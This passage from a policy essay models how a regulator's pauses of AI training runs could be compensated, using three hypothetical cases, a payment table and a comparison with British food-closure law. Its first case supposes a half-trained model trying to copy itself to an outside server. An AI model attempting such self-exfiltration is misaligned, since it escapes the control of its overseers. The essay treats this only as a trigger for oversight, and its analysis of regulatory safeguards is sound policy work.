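**A real danger.** Engineers notice that a half-trained model has tried to copy itself to an outside server, and they report it that afternoon. The agency pauses the run for 50 days while the engineers find the cause. The panel finds that the order was justified and that the company followed the rules.

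**An honest mistake.** A monitoring system reports that someone is copying a model's weights to a foreign address, and the agency orders a pause. The panel confirms the order on the tenth day. On the fifteenth, the company proves that the traffic came from a contractor's backup software, but the agency keeps the order in force until the twenty-fifth. The panel decides that the order was justified for the first 15 days and unjustified for the last ten.

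**A pretext.** To help a friend's company, an official plans to keep its main rival idle for 90 days. The order cites "an imminent danger" without evidence. The panel ends it on the tenth day and finds that it was unjustified from the start and singled out one company. The last column shows what happens if officials make these findings instead of the panel and blame the rival for breaking a safety rule.

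| Millions of dollars | Real danger | Honest mistake | Pretext, panel decides | Pretext, officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | 50 days | 25 days | 10 days | 90 days |
| Company's loss | 350 | 175 | 70 | 630 |
| Company receives | 50 | 35 | 45 | 0 |
| Treasury pays | 40 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Agency pays | 10 | 20 | 35 | 0 |

In the first case, payment changes the company's behavior only a little. The company still bears six sevenths of the loss, so it has almost as much reason as before to prevent the danger. But the schedule's $50 million isn't enough to make it report one, so reporting still depends mainly on the fine for hiding it. If officials had a 30 percent chance of discovering the danger anyway, that fine would have to exceed about $817 million without the payment and $650 million with it.

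The schedule should help most when a pause was an honest mistake. The agency could have saved $20 million of its own money by lifting the order on the fifteenth day, which gives it a good reason to read the company's evidence promptly. Unless its training run was failing anyway, the company also wants the order lifted, because even three times the rent covers less than half of its daily losses.

As in the earlier model of an official's decision, money hardly affects someone with enough to gain personally. The company's protection here comes from the panel, which reduces its loss from $630 million to $70 million before any compensation.

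### Who decides whether the danger was real

The hardest objection to any conditional rule is that the officials who abuse the power to order pauses may also control the findings that determine payment. They can declare a danger, which justifies the order, and then find the company at fault, which cancels the payment. A rule that pays for every pause at least stops them from avoiding payment this way. Kim and Lee similarly object that the economic models usually assume the government is neutral and competent, even though officials sometimes use the public interest as a pretext.

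The obvious reply is to give the decision to someone else, as British food law does. An inspector can serve a notice closing a kitchen immediately if there is an imminent risk to health. The notice lapses after three days unless the inspector's authority has applied to a court. The authority must compensate the owner for any loss from complying unless it applied in time and the court finds that the risk existed when the inspector served the notice. An arbitrator settles any dispute over the amount. This is close to the regulator rule, except that the court decides only whether there was a health risk and doesn't weigh that risk against the kitchen's profits.

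A half-trained AI model is much harder to inspect than a restaurant kitchen. Most people who understand such a system well work or have worked for an AI company, or own shares in one. Much of the evidence might be secret, although federal judges already review classified surveillance requests. Judges would be a safer choice than a panel inside the executive branch because they have life tenure, so a President can't dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. They would need technical advisers chosen by neither the agency nor the company, and they might still defer to officials who warned of a catastrophe.

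Even if the panel wrongly approved one in four pretextual pauses, it would cut their average length in the example from 90 days to 30. But wrongly lifting one in four justified pauses could be disastrous.

The statute could reduce that risk by setting different standards for the two decisions. On the tenth day, the panel would let the pause continue if the agency had credible evidence of danger. It would decide on compensation months later, with better information, when the agency would have to prove that its evidence had justified each day of the pause. If it couldn't, the agency would owe the higher rate, but doubt about who should pay would not have led anyone to restart a dangerous run.
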